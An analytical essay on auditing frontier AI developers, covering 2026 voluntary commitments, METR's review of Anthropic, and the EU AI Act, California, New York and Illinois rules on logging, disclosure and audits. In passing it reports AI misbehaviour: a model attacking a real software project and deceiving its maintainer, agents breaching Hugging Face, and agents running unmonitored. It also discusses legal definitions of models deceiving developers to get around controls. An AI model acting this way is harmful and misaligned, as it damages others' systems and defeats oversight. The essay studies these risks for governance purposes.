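The US government also returned to voluntary agreements in 2026. An executive order of June 2 led to the unpublished voluntary framework under which federal agencies review frontier models before their wider release. In a letter of September 9, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and 27 other organisations asked for the framework's release. They accepted that the government might need to withhold some parts, but argued that it had a duty to disclose the standards and requirements. They also warned that a framework known only to the largest companies would put smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage, and that Congress needed to see it before writing its own rules.

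At the end of September, after a meeting with President Trump, six companies signed the public Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, lists them as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Amazon and Microsoft, which both signed commitments in 2023, are not on the list. The document's four points cover internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, oversight staff with enough power to stop models from hacking into other systems, assessment by independent third parties, and an independent board committee to review the company's progress. The White House announced no means of enforcement, and Trump called the agreement "morally binding".

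The Joint Commitment contained no dates. The companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force in early December, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, sets them out (with SpaceX in place of xAI):

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
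| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

These dates make the pledge easier to check than most of the 2023 commitments, since outsiders can find out whether a company has named an auditor. But the companies have agreed only to hire an auditor, and as Stan points out, the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The published list also leaves out who qualifies as an auditor, what access the auditor will get, and whether anyone outside the company will see the findings.

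The order of the deadlines is also a little odd. The deadline for hiring an auditor falls a month before the deadline for the standards for the controls that the auditor would presumably examine. Each company sets its own standards, and it could meet the December deadline by hiring an auditor for only the lowest of the four assurance levels.

*The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, describes the commitment as in many ways a positive step, but one that leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, quoted by Duball, was less impressed and said that only liability, regulation and a change in the competition between developers can reduce the risks.

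### The case for the voluntary route

Supporters say that voluntary measures are quick, and Anthropic's arrangement with METR is evidence for this. Amodei promised in September to admit embedded evaluators, and six had access by mid-October. Few legislatures could have acted within a month, and Congress was then at an impasse over AI legislation.

Developers can be much slower, though, when a promise depends on the whole industry. The first of the 2023 commitments included testing by outsiders. More than three years later, the White House was still setting a date by which the leading developers would hire an auditor. The comparison is a little unfair because an audit takes more work than a round of outside testing, but it suggests that developers who make a promise quickly won't necessarily carry it out quickly.

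Voluntary arrangements are also flexible, which is useful in a field without settled methods. If a law had fixed the tests for frontier models in 2023, developers might still be running tests that had long been too easy for their models. Anthropic and METR have been able to change their terms from one review to the next, and a regulator could learn from the results which terms worked. But this flexibility also means that every developer's arrangement is different, so outsiders struggle to compare them.

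Voluntary practice can also shape later law. Wan and colleagues report that the EU's AI Act took up the 2023 index in its transparency requirements for general-purpose models. They run the index, so they have an interest in its influence, but legislators may plausibly have preferred disclosures that some companies had already managed to make. This supports voluntary measures as a first stage, but if their best result is to become compulsory, their supporters should want the law to follow.

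### Selective disclosure, missing penalties and withdrawal

Critics say that companies publish what flatters them, as the theory of costly disclosure predicts. The scores partly support this. Every signatory of the 2023 commitments described its models' capabilities, but most did not publish adequate information about how they protect model weights.

In its August risk report, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR found a central estimate just below 2 in the private version. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true overall figure was above 2. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less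 than two".

The public sentence was defensible, but it expressed more certainty than the company had. This mattered because the speed of AI research was one of the risks under review. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

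The same report is also evidence against the critics, because it contains several embarrassing admissions. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, goes through them. Anthropic disclosed that it had exposed models' written reasoning to grading, that it had trained directly on misaligned behaviour in a production run, and that agents with access to sensitive resources had run unmonitored and unrestricted. Outsiders would have had little chance of discovering any of this. Preparing for review can also uncover problems. Anthropic found its fourth cybersecurity incident while gathering transcripts for METR. A company can still describe some failures too favourably while being unusually frank about others.

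Other failures become public without the company disclosing them. In September, The New York Times reported, based on internal emails, that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about its models' cybersecurity months before its agents breached Hugging Face. An auditor with access to decision records might have found those concerns earlier.

The lack of a penalty is clearest in the 2023 record, where eleven companies published nothing adequate about protecting model weights and faced no consequence under the commitments. Low scores in an academic study are a mild punishment, particularly for companies that few people expected to lead on safety. A company that falsely claims to have kept a pledge might still face legal trouble, since the US Federal Trade Commission can act against firms that deceive their customers. But Duball noticed that the commission was not among the agencies Trump named to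 deal with bad actors.

Companies can also become less open without breaking a rule, as AI21 Labs did when it stopped publishing its energy figures and Meta did when its index score halved. The 2023 commitments have lasted better, at least on paper, as no one revoked them when the government rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI.

The same weakness affects outside assessment. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small and too close to the company, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has there. The last point seems right, even though METR's published reviews show that it is willing to disagree with Anthropic. Ending the arrangement would hurt Anthropic's reputation, and more so because of its public promise. Under the December pledges, a company could dismiss its auditor before the work was finished and still meet every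 published deadline. The public might hear of the dismissal only from the auditor, whose contract may not allow it to speak.

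## What current laws require developers to record, publish and have checked

A developer that dismisses a voluntary auditor breaks no law. Legislators in the EU and three American states have begun to limit that freedom. Their laws impose three kinds of duty that matter for auditing:

- A *duty to record* makes a developer create or keep evidence.
- A *duty to publish* makes it release information to the public or report it to a regulator.
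- A *duty to be checked* makes it let an outsider examine the evidence.

The first state laws required developers to publish information. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the newest law as a shift from transparency to verification.

### Duties to record

The most explicit logging duty is in Article 12 of the EU's AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over their lifetime (Future of Life Institute, *Article 12*). The Act defines high risk mainly by use, so a tool that screens job applicants is high-risk but an ordinary chatbot is not. AI used as a safety component in certain regulated products, such as lifts, is also high-risk.

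The logs must record events that help people spot new risks or substantial changes to the system, monitor it after sale, and oversee it in use. The provider (the company that sells the system under its own name) must work out which events these are. The article lists fields only for remote biometric identification, such as a system that searches for faces in a crowd. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, the input that produced a match, and who verified the result.

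The minimum list requires a record of the input only when a search led to a match. An auditor could therefore examine wrongful matches but might have no record of the faces the system failed to recognise. The list also doesn't require a record of which version of the model ran the search.

The appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping* suggests meeting Article 12 with ordinary engineering tools, including a log of each output, records of training experiments and identifiers for datasets, though the article names none of these. A provider would probably need some record of versions anyway, because it is hard to spot a substantial change without knowing what the system was like before. The Act's separate rules on technical documentation require the provider to state a high-risk system's version and include dated, signed test reports.

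*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 paper, argues that logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and model versions are not enough to comply with Article 12. Many serious failures come from confusion over who was responsible for what, or from human oversight that never took place. A log may show that a recruiter accepted the system's ranking of applicants without showing whether the recruiter read any applications. This is a good reason to log more, but the legal claim seems too strong, since in Article 12 only the requirements for biometric systems mention the people who check results.

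Under the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19*, providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws, particularly data protection laws, provide otherwise. Organisations that use the systems have a similar duty. The six-month minimum might have been too short to preserve the record of Anthropic's January 2026 incident, which the company found in August.

None of these requirements applies yet. The logging duty was due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk uses, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it. It now starts on December 2, 2027 for the uses the Act lists, such as hiring, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. The regulation's stated reason is that technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late.

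The rules do not apply to systems already on the market by those dates unless their design later changes significantly. A company could therefore start selling a hiring tool in November 2027 and never have to add logging, as long as it made no significant design changes. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design does not change.

Article 12 covers high-risk systems, not the general-purpose models that companies build them on. Developers of general-purpose models must instead keep technical documentation of how they trained, tested and evaluated them. *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information* (SpringLex, 2024) lets the European Commission demand this documentation and any further information it needs to assess compliance, but an auditor hired by a customer has no such right.

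The Digital Omnibus also lets the Commission's AI Office order a company to keep data and documents. This power covers products built on a general-purpose model by the company that made the model, with some exceptions. It also covers AI in very large online platforms and search engines. The office could use it to stop a company from deleting logs during an investigation.

The American state laws do not require usage logs, but they require developers to keep, for five years, any information they redact from the documents they must publish. An auditor could later compare the redacted and unredacted versions to see whether the company had used redactions to hide something embarrassing.

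### Duties to publish

California, New York and Illinois use the same two thresholds. A *frontier model* is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A *large frontier developer* is a company that has trained or begun training such a model and that, with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

California's SB 53, the first of the three laws, took effect on January 1, 2026, as the National Law Review's *California Enacts SB 53* (2025) reports. The law, which AGORA reproduces in full as *California SB 53* (2025), requires a large frontier developer to write, publish and follow a safety framework for catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is the risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to causing over $1 billion in damage. The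 definition covers incidents in which the model helps to make weapons, acts without human oversight or escapes control.

SB 53 requires the framework to describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, the safeguards, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights and the risks of internal use. The law doesn't set the thresholds or require any particular amount of outside assessment, so a developer that rarely uses outside assessors could apparently comply by describing that approach accurately.

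Even so, publication makes it harder to weaken a framework quietly. A developer that makes a material change must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A developer also breaks the law if it fails to follow its own framework.

Every frontier developer must also publish a *transparency report* when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Smaller developers need to give only their website, a way to contact them, and the model's release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses and any restrictions, so they don't have to report any safety results. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, how much outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took under the framework.

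If a large developer's framework includes weapons tests, the public should therefore learn that the company ran them and roughly what it found. The law does not require the company to publish the test questions, the number of runs or a fingerprint of the model it tested. It bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. This gives readers more reason to trust the published summary than a voluntary one, but outsiders still have no right to inspect the evidence behind it.

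Other reports go only to the state. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. All frontier developers must report a *critical safety incident* within 15 days of discovering it, or tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The public will see only anonymised totals each year.

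The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. It covers theft of a model's weights, tampering with them, or loss of control of a model, but only if someone is hurt. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and cases where a model deceives its own developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Deception during tests designed to provoke it doesn't count. The July 2026 incident in which Mythos 5 attacked a real software project would probably not have qualified, because AISI found no resulting harm and the model deceived the project's maintainer, not Anthropic. AISI and Anthropic voluntarily published far more about the incident than these laws would have required anyone to report.

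New York's law follows California's closely. Pozza, Scott and White (2026) record that the governor signed it in December 2025 and signed an amended version in March 2026. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on January 1, 2027, and differs from SB 53 in several ways that matter for auditing:

- The framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject.
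- The deadline for incident reports is 72 hours, counted from when the developer has reason to believe that an incident has occurred.
- Large developers must file a statement of their identity, owners and contacts every two years.
- A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write further rules, and may consider requiring more reporting or publication.

The rule-making power may turn out to be the most important of these. The office could ask for more information after an incident, for example, without waiting for a new statute. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that an earlier version of the bill would have required large developers to hire outside auditors, but neither New York nor California kept such a requirement in its final law.

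The EU requires developers to publish less but report more to its regulator. Providers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training content, give technical information to companies that build on their models, and have a copyright policy. AI Tech Connect's *What activates on 2 August 2026* notes that these duties have applied since August 2025. Developers of models with *systemic risk*, which the AI Act presumes above 10^25 training operations, must also test the models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office.

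A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 explains the Act's requirements in more detail, and developers can use it to show that they comply. Those who sign its safety chapter agree to send the AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model with systemic risk. They have to publish summaries of these documents only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, so much of the evidence may never become public.

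*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains the thinking behind SB 53, which is that companies design their own safety practices and disclose evidence about them, while public bodies verify their claims. The report adds that California still needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. SB 53 doesn't require an audit or give the state a specific power to inspect a model, which supports this concern. It is also hard for outsiders to check whether a model meets the law's training threshold, and the law tells the state's Department of Technology to consider this when it recommends changes to the definitions.

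### The annual audit in Illinois

Illinois's governor, JB Pritzker, signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in early July 2026. The act copies much of SB 53 and adopts New York's 72-hour deadline for incident reports. It also requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later. Neither SB 53 nor the New York law includes this duty, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

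The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with Section 10 of the Illinois Act, which requires developers to publish and follow a safety framework, issue transparency reports, send the state summaries of risks from internal use, and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls these audits "safety audits of frontier AI models", which is broader than what the text describes.

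Incident reporting is in Section 15, so on a literal reading the audit does not cover it directly. But the Act's description of the federal rules that could substitute for its own seems to imply that the audits cover incident reporting as well.

An Illinois audit could only partly check a developer's claim that its model won't help anyone make a biological weapon. If the developer's framework promises tests before every release, the auditor can check that the developer ran them on time and acted on the results. If the framework allows release below a certain danger score, the auditor can check the model's score. But the Act doesn't require the auditor to decide whether that limit was low enough, or whether a better test would have found a problem.

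The ban on false statements could lead an auditor to examine safety more directly. Suppose a developer publicly says its tests found that the model gave no useful help with weapons, but its internal results show several detailed answers. An auditor who finds those results has evidence of a violation, even if the developer followed its framework. If the developer relied on a weak test that it honestly believed in, its statement would probably fall under the exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.

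#### What the auditor may see

The developer must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it published under the Act. The Act doesn't define "materials". Test results, release records and internal policies seem to qualify, but the Act doesn't mention access to the model's weights, an interface for running new tests, or interviews with staff. An auditor who needs any of these to check a promise in the framework would have to argue that they are reasonably necessary.

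To protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, national security or public safety, the developer can require the auditor to work on its premises and maintain confidentiality, and can restrict the auditor from taking notes or from copying, keeping or removing materials. An auditor who can't keep notes may struggle to defend a critical finding months later. The Act doesn't specify who decides when a restriction is so strict that it prevents an effective audit.

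The audit must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Financial auditors have had such standards for decades, but frontier AI auditors are still developing theirs. The Act sets no assurance level. An auditor could comply with document access close to AAL-2 in the scheme of Brundage and colleagues, but with fewer model tests than AAL-1 involves. The Act does include rules on the auditor's competence and financial independence.

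#### What the report contains and who reads it

The auditor's report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, describe and explain any material deviations, and recommend improvements where appropriate. It must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for them have real authority. To help readers judge the audit itself, the report must disclose who worked on it, their conflicts of interest, their methods and the kinds of information they reviewed. The lead auditor signs the report.

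The developer may be able to redact parts of the description of the auditor's methods from the public copy. The Act also does not specifically require the auditor to list requests the developer refused, though such a list would be useful.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. It must describe and justify its redactions as far as secrecy allows. It must keep the full report while a frontier model is deployed and for five years afterward.

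The two state bodies can ask for access to the report, but the Act still allows the same redactions, so it gives them no clear right to read the full version. The Act exempts any unredacted reports and auditors' working papers that the state holds from freedom-of-information requests, so the drafters evidently expected that the state might obtain them. The attorney general might do so in a lawsuit, for example.

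The Act also requires large developers to publish the safety summaries in their transparency reports in a machine-readable format, "to facilitate verification of model claims". A researcher could write a program to collect every developer's stated results and flag changes between models. This will work well only if developers use the same fields and units, which the Act doesn't specify. The Act doesn't require the audit report to be machine-readable.

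The transparency and incident rules start on January 1, 2027, but the framework duty and the audit requirement start together in January 2028. An auditor hired that month would have almost no history of compliance under Illinois law to examine, so the first audits may show more about whether the right documents exist than about whether staff follow them.

### The Commission's power to examine models

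Under *Article 92* of the EU's AI Act, the AI Office may evaluate a general-purpose model itself to check compliance when the information it has requested is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation, and may discuss the developer's internal tests and safeguards with the developer before demanding access to the model.

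Article 92 mentions access through an interface and "further appropriate technical means", including source code. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) adds much more detail. The Commission can ask for access to the model's weights and the infrastructure that hosts it, and for the ability to inspect and change the system's state while using it. It can demand every level of access that the developer gives its own employees, and more if the evaluation needs it. It can also specify the speed and capacity of the connection, so a developer can't comply by providing an interface too slow to use.

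The Commission can require the developer to switch off logging of the Commission's access, to the extent needed to protect the evaluation, because the developer could otherwise see from the logs which questions the evaluators asked. Without those logs, however, the developer would have less evidence if it later disputed how the Commission had run a test.

These powers go far beyond the access that Illinois guarantees, and could support the kind of white-box audit that Brundage and colleagues place at AAL-3. But the Commission has to decide to use them, so a developer in the EU may never be evaluated, whereas Illinois requires every large developer to be audited every year. Neither Article 92 nor the new regulation requires the Commission to publish its findings.

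The European Commission has had the power to evaluate models since August 2, 2026, and the detailed access rules entered into force eight days later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Developers can be fined for failing to give the Commission access, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

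### Hooks that the laws name and hooks they leave out

The laws specify what developers must report in much more detail than what evidence must support those reports. A developer could meet many of these duties without building some of the inspection features that an auditor would most want.

| Hook | What the laws require | What they leave to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Logs of use and actions | The EU requires event logs for high-risk systems | Which events to log, except for biometric systems; any usage logs for frontier models under the state laws |
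| Version records | EU documentation states a high-risk system's version | A version identifier on each output; fingerprints of weights, prompts and filters |
| Training records | The EU requires technical documentation and a public summary of training content | Full records of each training run, including what the model was rewarded for |
| Decision records | State frameworks describe how safety reviews feed into release decisions | Minutes, objections and reasons for overriding a rule |
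| Records of internal use | State laws require summaries of risk assessments | A register of which teams and agents used which model |
| Test interface | The EU requires access when the Commission demands it | Building an interface in advance; giving one to private auditors |
| Tamper-evident storage | None of these provisions names it | Whether to use hash chains or outside copies |

An audit duty can encourage developers to keep records that the law doesn't specifically require. If a developer promises in its framework that a safety committee will review every launch, an Illinois auditor will want evidence that it did, and dated minutes are the obvious way to provide it. But the developer writes the framework, so it can avoid creating some records by promising less.

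### The main duties compared

The main penalty clauses in all three state laws cover only large frontier developers, although smaller frontier developers must also publish transparency reports and report incidents. Hannes Snellman's *Chapter XII* gives the same maximum fine for the EU's logging rules as for general-purpose models. The table shows the highest penalty for the main duties and leaves out smaller charges, such as the $1,000 a day that New York and Illinois can impose for failing to register.

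| Law | Duty | Trigger | Recipient | Maximum penalty | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 12 and 19 | Record events and keep the logs for at least six months | Providing a high-risk system | The provider keeps the logs; regulators can request them | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher | December 2, 2027 for listed uses; August 2, 2028 for regulated products |
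| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Keep technical documentation; publish a summary of training content | Offering a general-purpose model in the EU | The Commission on request; business customers; the public | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher | August 2, 2025, with enforcement from August 2, 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Publish a framework and transparency reports; report incidents within 15 days | Being a large frontier developer; releasing a frontier model; discovering an incident | The public; the Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation | January 1, 2026 |
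| New York RAISE Act | Publish a detailed framework and transparency reports; report incidents within 72 hours | The same as in California | The public; an office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315, publication | Publish a framework and transparency reports; report incidents within 72 hours | The same as in California | The public; the emergency management agency; the attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | January 1, 2027, but 2028 for the framework |
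| Illinois SB 315, audit | Hire an independent auditor every year | Being a large frontier developer | The auditor sees the materials; the public and the state get a redacted report | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | January 1, 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | Give access to the model | A decision by the Commission | The Commission and its appointed experts | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher | August 2, 2026 |

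## How a legal duty changes what developers do

A legal duty puts a price on refusing. A developer that cares only about money will comply when

k ≤ pF + r

where k is the cost of complying, p is the chance that the authorities detect and prove a violation, F is the fine, and r is everything else the developer expects to lose by breaking the law, such as customers. Many companies also obey laws because their managers think they should. The condition is most useful for predicting what reluctant developers will do, and those are the ones a mandate has to reach.

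### What the Illinois fine can deter

Illinois can fine a developer at most $1 million for a first violation of SB 315. The law's main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the fine is less than 0.2% of such a developer's annual revenue. If a violation has a 50% chance of being detected, the expected fine is at most $500,000, and the fine alone outweighs the savings from the violation only if they are below that amount. Brundage and colleagues estimated that an audit at the second of their four assurance levels would cost at least twice that amount.

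The table shows the largest saving that the maximum fine alone would outweigh. The last column assumes a developer with €10 billion in turnover, for which the EU's maximum fine of 3% is €300 million.

| Chance of detection | Illinois, first violation | Illinois, later violation | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $100,000 | $300,000 | €30 million |
| 50% | $500,000 | $1.5 million | €150 million |
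| 90% | $900,000 | $2.7 million | €270 million |

The chance of detection, p, also depends on what the law requires. If developers must publish an audit report, anyone can see when one is missing, so p is close to 1, and a developer that skipped a $1 million audit would save little or nothing.

A developer that skips a safety test it promised in its framework is much harder to catch and may save far more. Suppose it earns $10 billion a year and expects a new model to raise that by 10%, or about $2.7 million a day. If the test would delay the launch by a week, skipping it brings in about $19 million. A $3 million fine would not outweigh that, even if the developer were certain to be caught.

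The decision therefore depends on r. If skipping the test carries a 10% chance of losing a $200 million contract, r is $20 million, and the developer should run the test. Someone injured by the model might also cite the violation in court, investors might sue if the company had told them it was complying, and legislators might respond with a stricter law. Employees can raise p by reporting violations that don't appear in the logs, and SB 53 protects some who report risks or violations, according to a California Assembly analysis of the bill. The fine also matters beyond its amount, because an official finding gives customers and courts a reason to believe the violation happened.

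### What a mandate can do that choice cannot

A mandate applies to developers that would never volunteer. In the earlier example, a developer with a 20% chance of creating a damaging record would refuse even a free auditing hook, because it expected to lose $16 million and gain only $10 million. A law would change its decision only if pF + r were at least $6 million. The first Illinois fine is too small to change the decision on its own, even if detection were certain.

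A law can also remove the cost of going first. The developer that opened up alone lost $2 million, but it gained $1 million once its rivals' faults were public too. If a law gives every developer the same deadline, nobody has to move first and hope the others follow. Some developers would close again if the law disappeared, because openness no longer sets them apart. The law keeps them open as long as the penalty for closing is larger than what they would gain from it.

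The third advantage of a legal duty is that it can make a missing report a violation in itself once a deadline passes. When reporting is voluntary, customers are often too generous towards developers that stay silent. The duty has this effect only if outsiders know whom the law covers. In New York City they didn't, so they couldn't tell whether a missing report was a violation.

### New York City's hiring-algorithm law

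Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish the results and notify applicants. The auditor calculates *impact ratios* by sex and race. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. Under a rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 may indicate discrimination, but the city's law sets no minimum.

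For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 Cornell University students searched for these documents as a job applicant might, spending up to 30 minutes per employer on its website and its profiles on two job sites. After checking the students' finds and emailing the employers, the researchers counted 18 audit reports and 13 notices among 391 employers. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit, an only slightly higher rate.

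The study doesn't show that about 95% of the employers broke the law. Some may not have used a hiring tool. Others may have used one the law doesn't cover, since it applies only to tools that replace or "substantially" assist human judgment, for instance because the tool's score counts for more than any other criterion. Two employers could therefore use identical software and only one would need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether the law covers its tool, and nobody outside can see how it weighs the score.

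Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. The researchers call this "null compliance", meaning that a missing report proves neither compliance nor a violation. They could count the employers that complied but couldn't calculate what share of covered employers did.

Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, which is suspiciously few, because auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, if not most, fall below that level. Several auditors had clients that paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had taken down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 in two demographic categories, though possibly because it had stopped using the tool in New York.

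An employer could save money by withholding a bad audit. The researchers put the maximum fine at $547,500 a year, or $1,500 a day, while a discrimination case could cost much more. For an employer with a bad result, the cost k includes the lawsuits that publication might bring as well as the auditor's fee. A frontier developer in Illinois could face the same problem if its audit report contained evidence useful to someone suing it.

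Enforcement was weak too. The city relied on complaints, and the researchers knew of no complaints. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes a review in which the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective" and its compliance checks inaccurate. The city had examined 32 companies and identified one violation, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies. If all 17 were real, p was about 0.06 even for companies under examination, and the expected fine was at most about $32,000 a year.

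Groves (2024), in *Code & conduct*, found only about 20 employers in the city that had completed and published an audit. Groves judged the law a failure overall but credited it with giving auditors a standard test. Auditors reported that the law had led some companies to adopt broader responsible-AI practices. One interviewee compared the law to a first pancake, which always comes out badly but improves the ones after it.

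Frontier developers are unlikely to disappear from view like this, because there are only a handful of them and a regulator can check each one's website in an afternoon. The study is more useful as a warning about laws that let companies decide privately whether a duty applies to them. The American frontier laws do something similar for individual models, because only the developer knows how much computing went into training each one.

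### The 10^26 threshold

In October 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) cited outside estimates that only a few models exceeded the state laws' threshold of 10^26 operations. It expected other major labs to exceed the threshold soon, but warned that more efficient training could leave riskier models below it.

That has now happened, at least at one company. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 used less than 10^26 operations, and that some of these advanced the frontier. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) quotes the statement that many of the models used "considerably less", and notes a clarification on social media that the figure includes training done after a model's initial training on text.

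The state laws also count that later training, so most of Anthropic's 2026 models are apparently not frontier models under any of them. The company doesn't owe the public a transparency report when it releases a non-frontier model. If someone stole such a model's weights and used them to hurt people, the theft itself would not count as a critical safety incident.

Anthropic is probably still a large frontier developer, because training a single model above the threshold is enough. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, guessed that the Mythos and Fable models were above it and that Opus 5.5 probably was too. Outsiders can only guess which models are above the threshold, so New York's problem arises here as well. If a developer publishes no transparency report for a model, outsiders can't tell whether the model was below the threshold or the developer broke the law.

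There is no sign that Anthropic kept its models small to avoid regulation. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, and the company publishes far more about its models than these laws require. Few companies would give up a much better model or turn away customers to avoid these laws, because complying costs a few million dollars at most. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* reports a worry about a "regulatory cliff", in which companies deliberately stay just under the computing or revenue threshold. A developer might trim a planned training run slightly if it was already close to the threshold.

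Algorithmic progress is a bigger problem than evasion. If a dangerous ability takes 3 × 10^26 operations to produce today and algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a developer can produce it with 10^26 operations after one year and about 3 × 10^25 after two. The law then no longer covers the model, even though nobody tried to avoid it.

Lowering the American threshold to the EU's 10^25 operations would offset about two years of progress at the same rate, and would also cover more companies. *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that a proposed federal threshold of 10^25 would burden smaller developers and help richer ones. Sacks put leading models at roughly 10^27 operations, or 100 times the proposed threshold. If Kaplan's figures are right, some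 leading models are at less than ten times the threshold.

Concern about the burden on small developers is reasonable, and legislators can address it with the revenue threshold, as the state laws already do for their heaviest duties. They could also apply those duties to every highly capable model from a company that has ever trained one above the compute threshold. This would have covered the Claude models that Kaplan described, but not a risky model from a company that had never passed that threshold. Carnegie gives the example of DeepSeek, whose models were trained with less than 10^26 operations. The US government's AI testing centre found them far easier to hijack or jailbreak than comparable models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

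A threshold based on capabilities would be closer to what legislators care about, but a lasting one is hard to define. Kaplan discusses *pretraining loss*, which measures how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed it as part of voluntary limits on the pace of development. Pretraining loss does not depend on the second stage, reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code and solve science problems, so if a law used loss alone, a developer could stay within the limit and still use reinforcement learning to make a model much more capable.

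### Promises that become vaguer

A developer that expects an Illinois auditor to check it against its own safety framework has a reason to promise less.

Suppose a developer is considering a specific promise, such as running twelve named tests on every version of a model before release. The promise would earn it $1 million in extra trust. There is a 20% chance that it will break the promise at some point, perhaps under pressure to match a competitor, and if anyone proves this it will lose $11 million in fines and business. Without an audit, the chance of anyone proving it is 5%, so the promise has an expected cost of

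0.2 × 0.05 × $11 million = $0.11 million

and the developer makes it. With a good annual audit, the chance rises to 90%, the expected cost rises to $1.98 million, and the developer promises "appropriate testing" instead.

The audit would then find no deviations, and readers might conclude that safety had improved. A developer could also comply by doing the minimum. In New York, none of the published audit reports included enough explanation to help an applicant decide whether to apply, and one omitted impact ratios for race.

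Illinois's first audits are due in 2028, so this remains a prediction. Several things could limit the problem. Some customers will pay more for a specific promise because an auditor checks it, which raises the $1 million figure. Developers have already published frameworks, so anyone can compare a new version with the old one. New York State's requirement to describe practices "in detail" should help only a little, because a company can meet it by describing a weak practice in detail.

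### Audits under the EU's Digital Services Act

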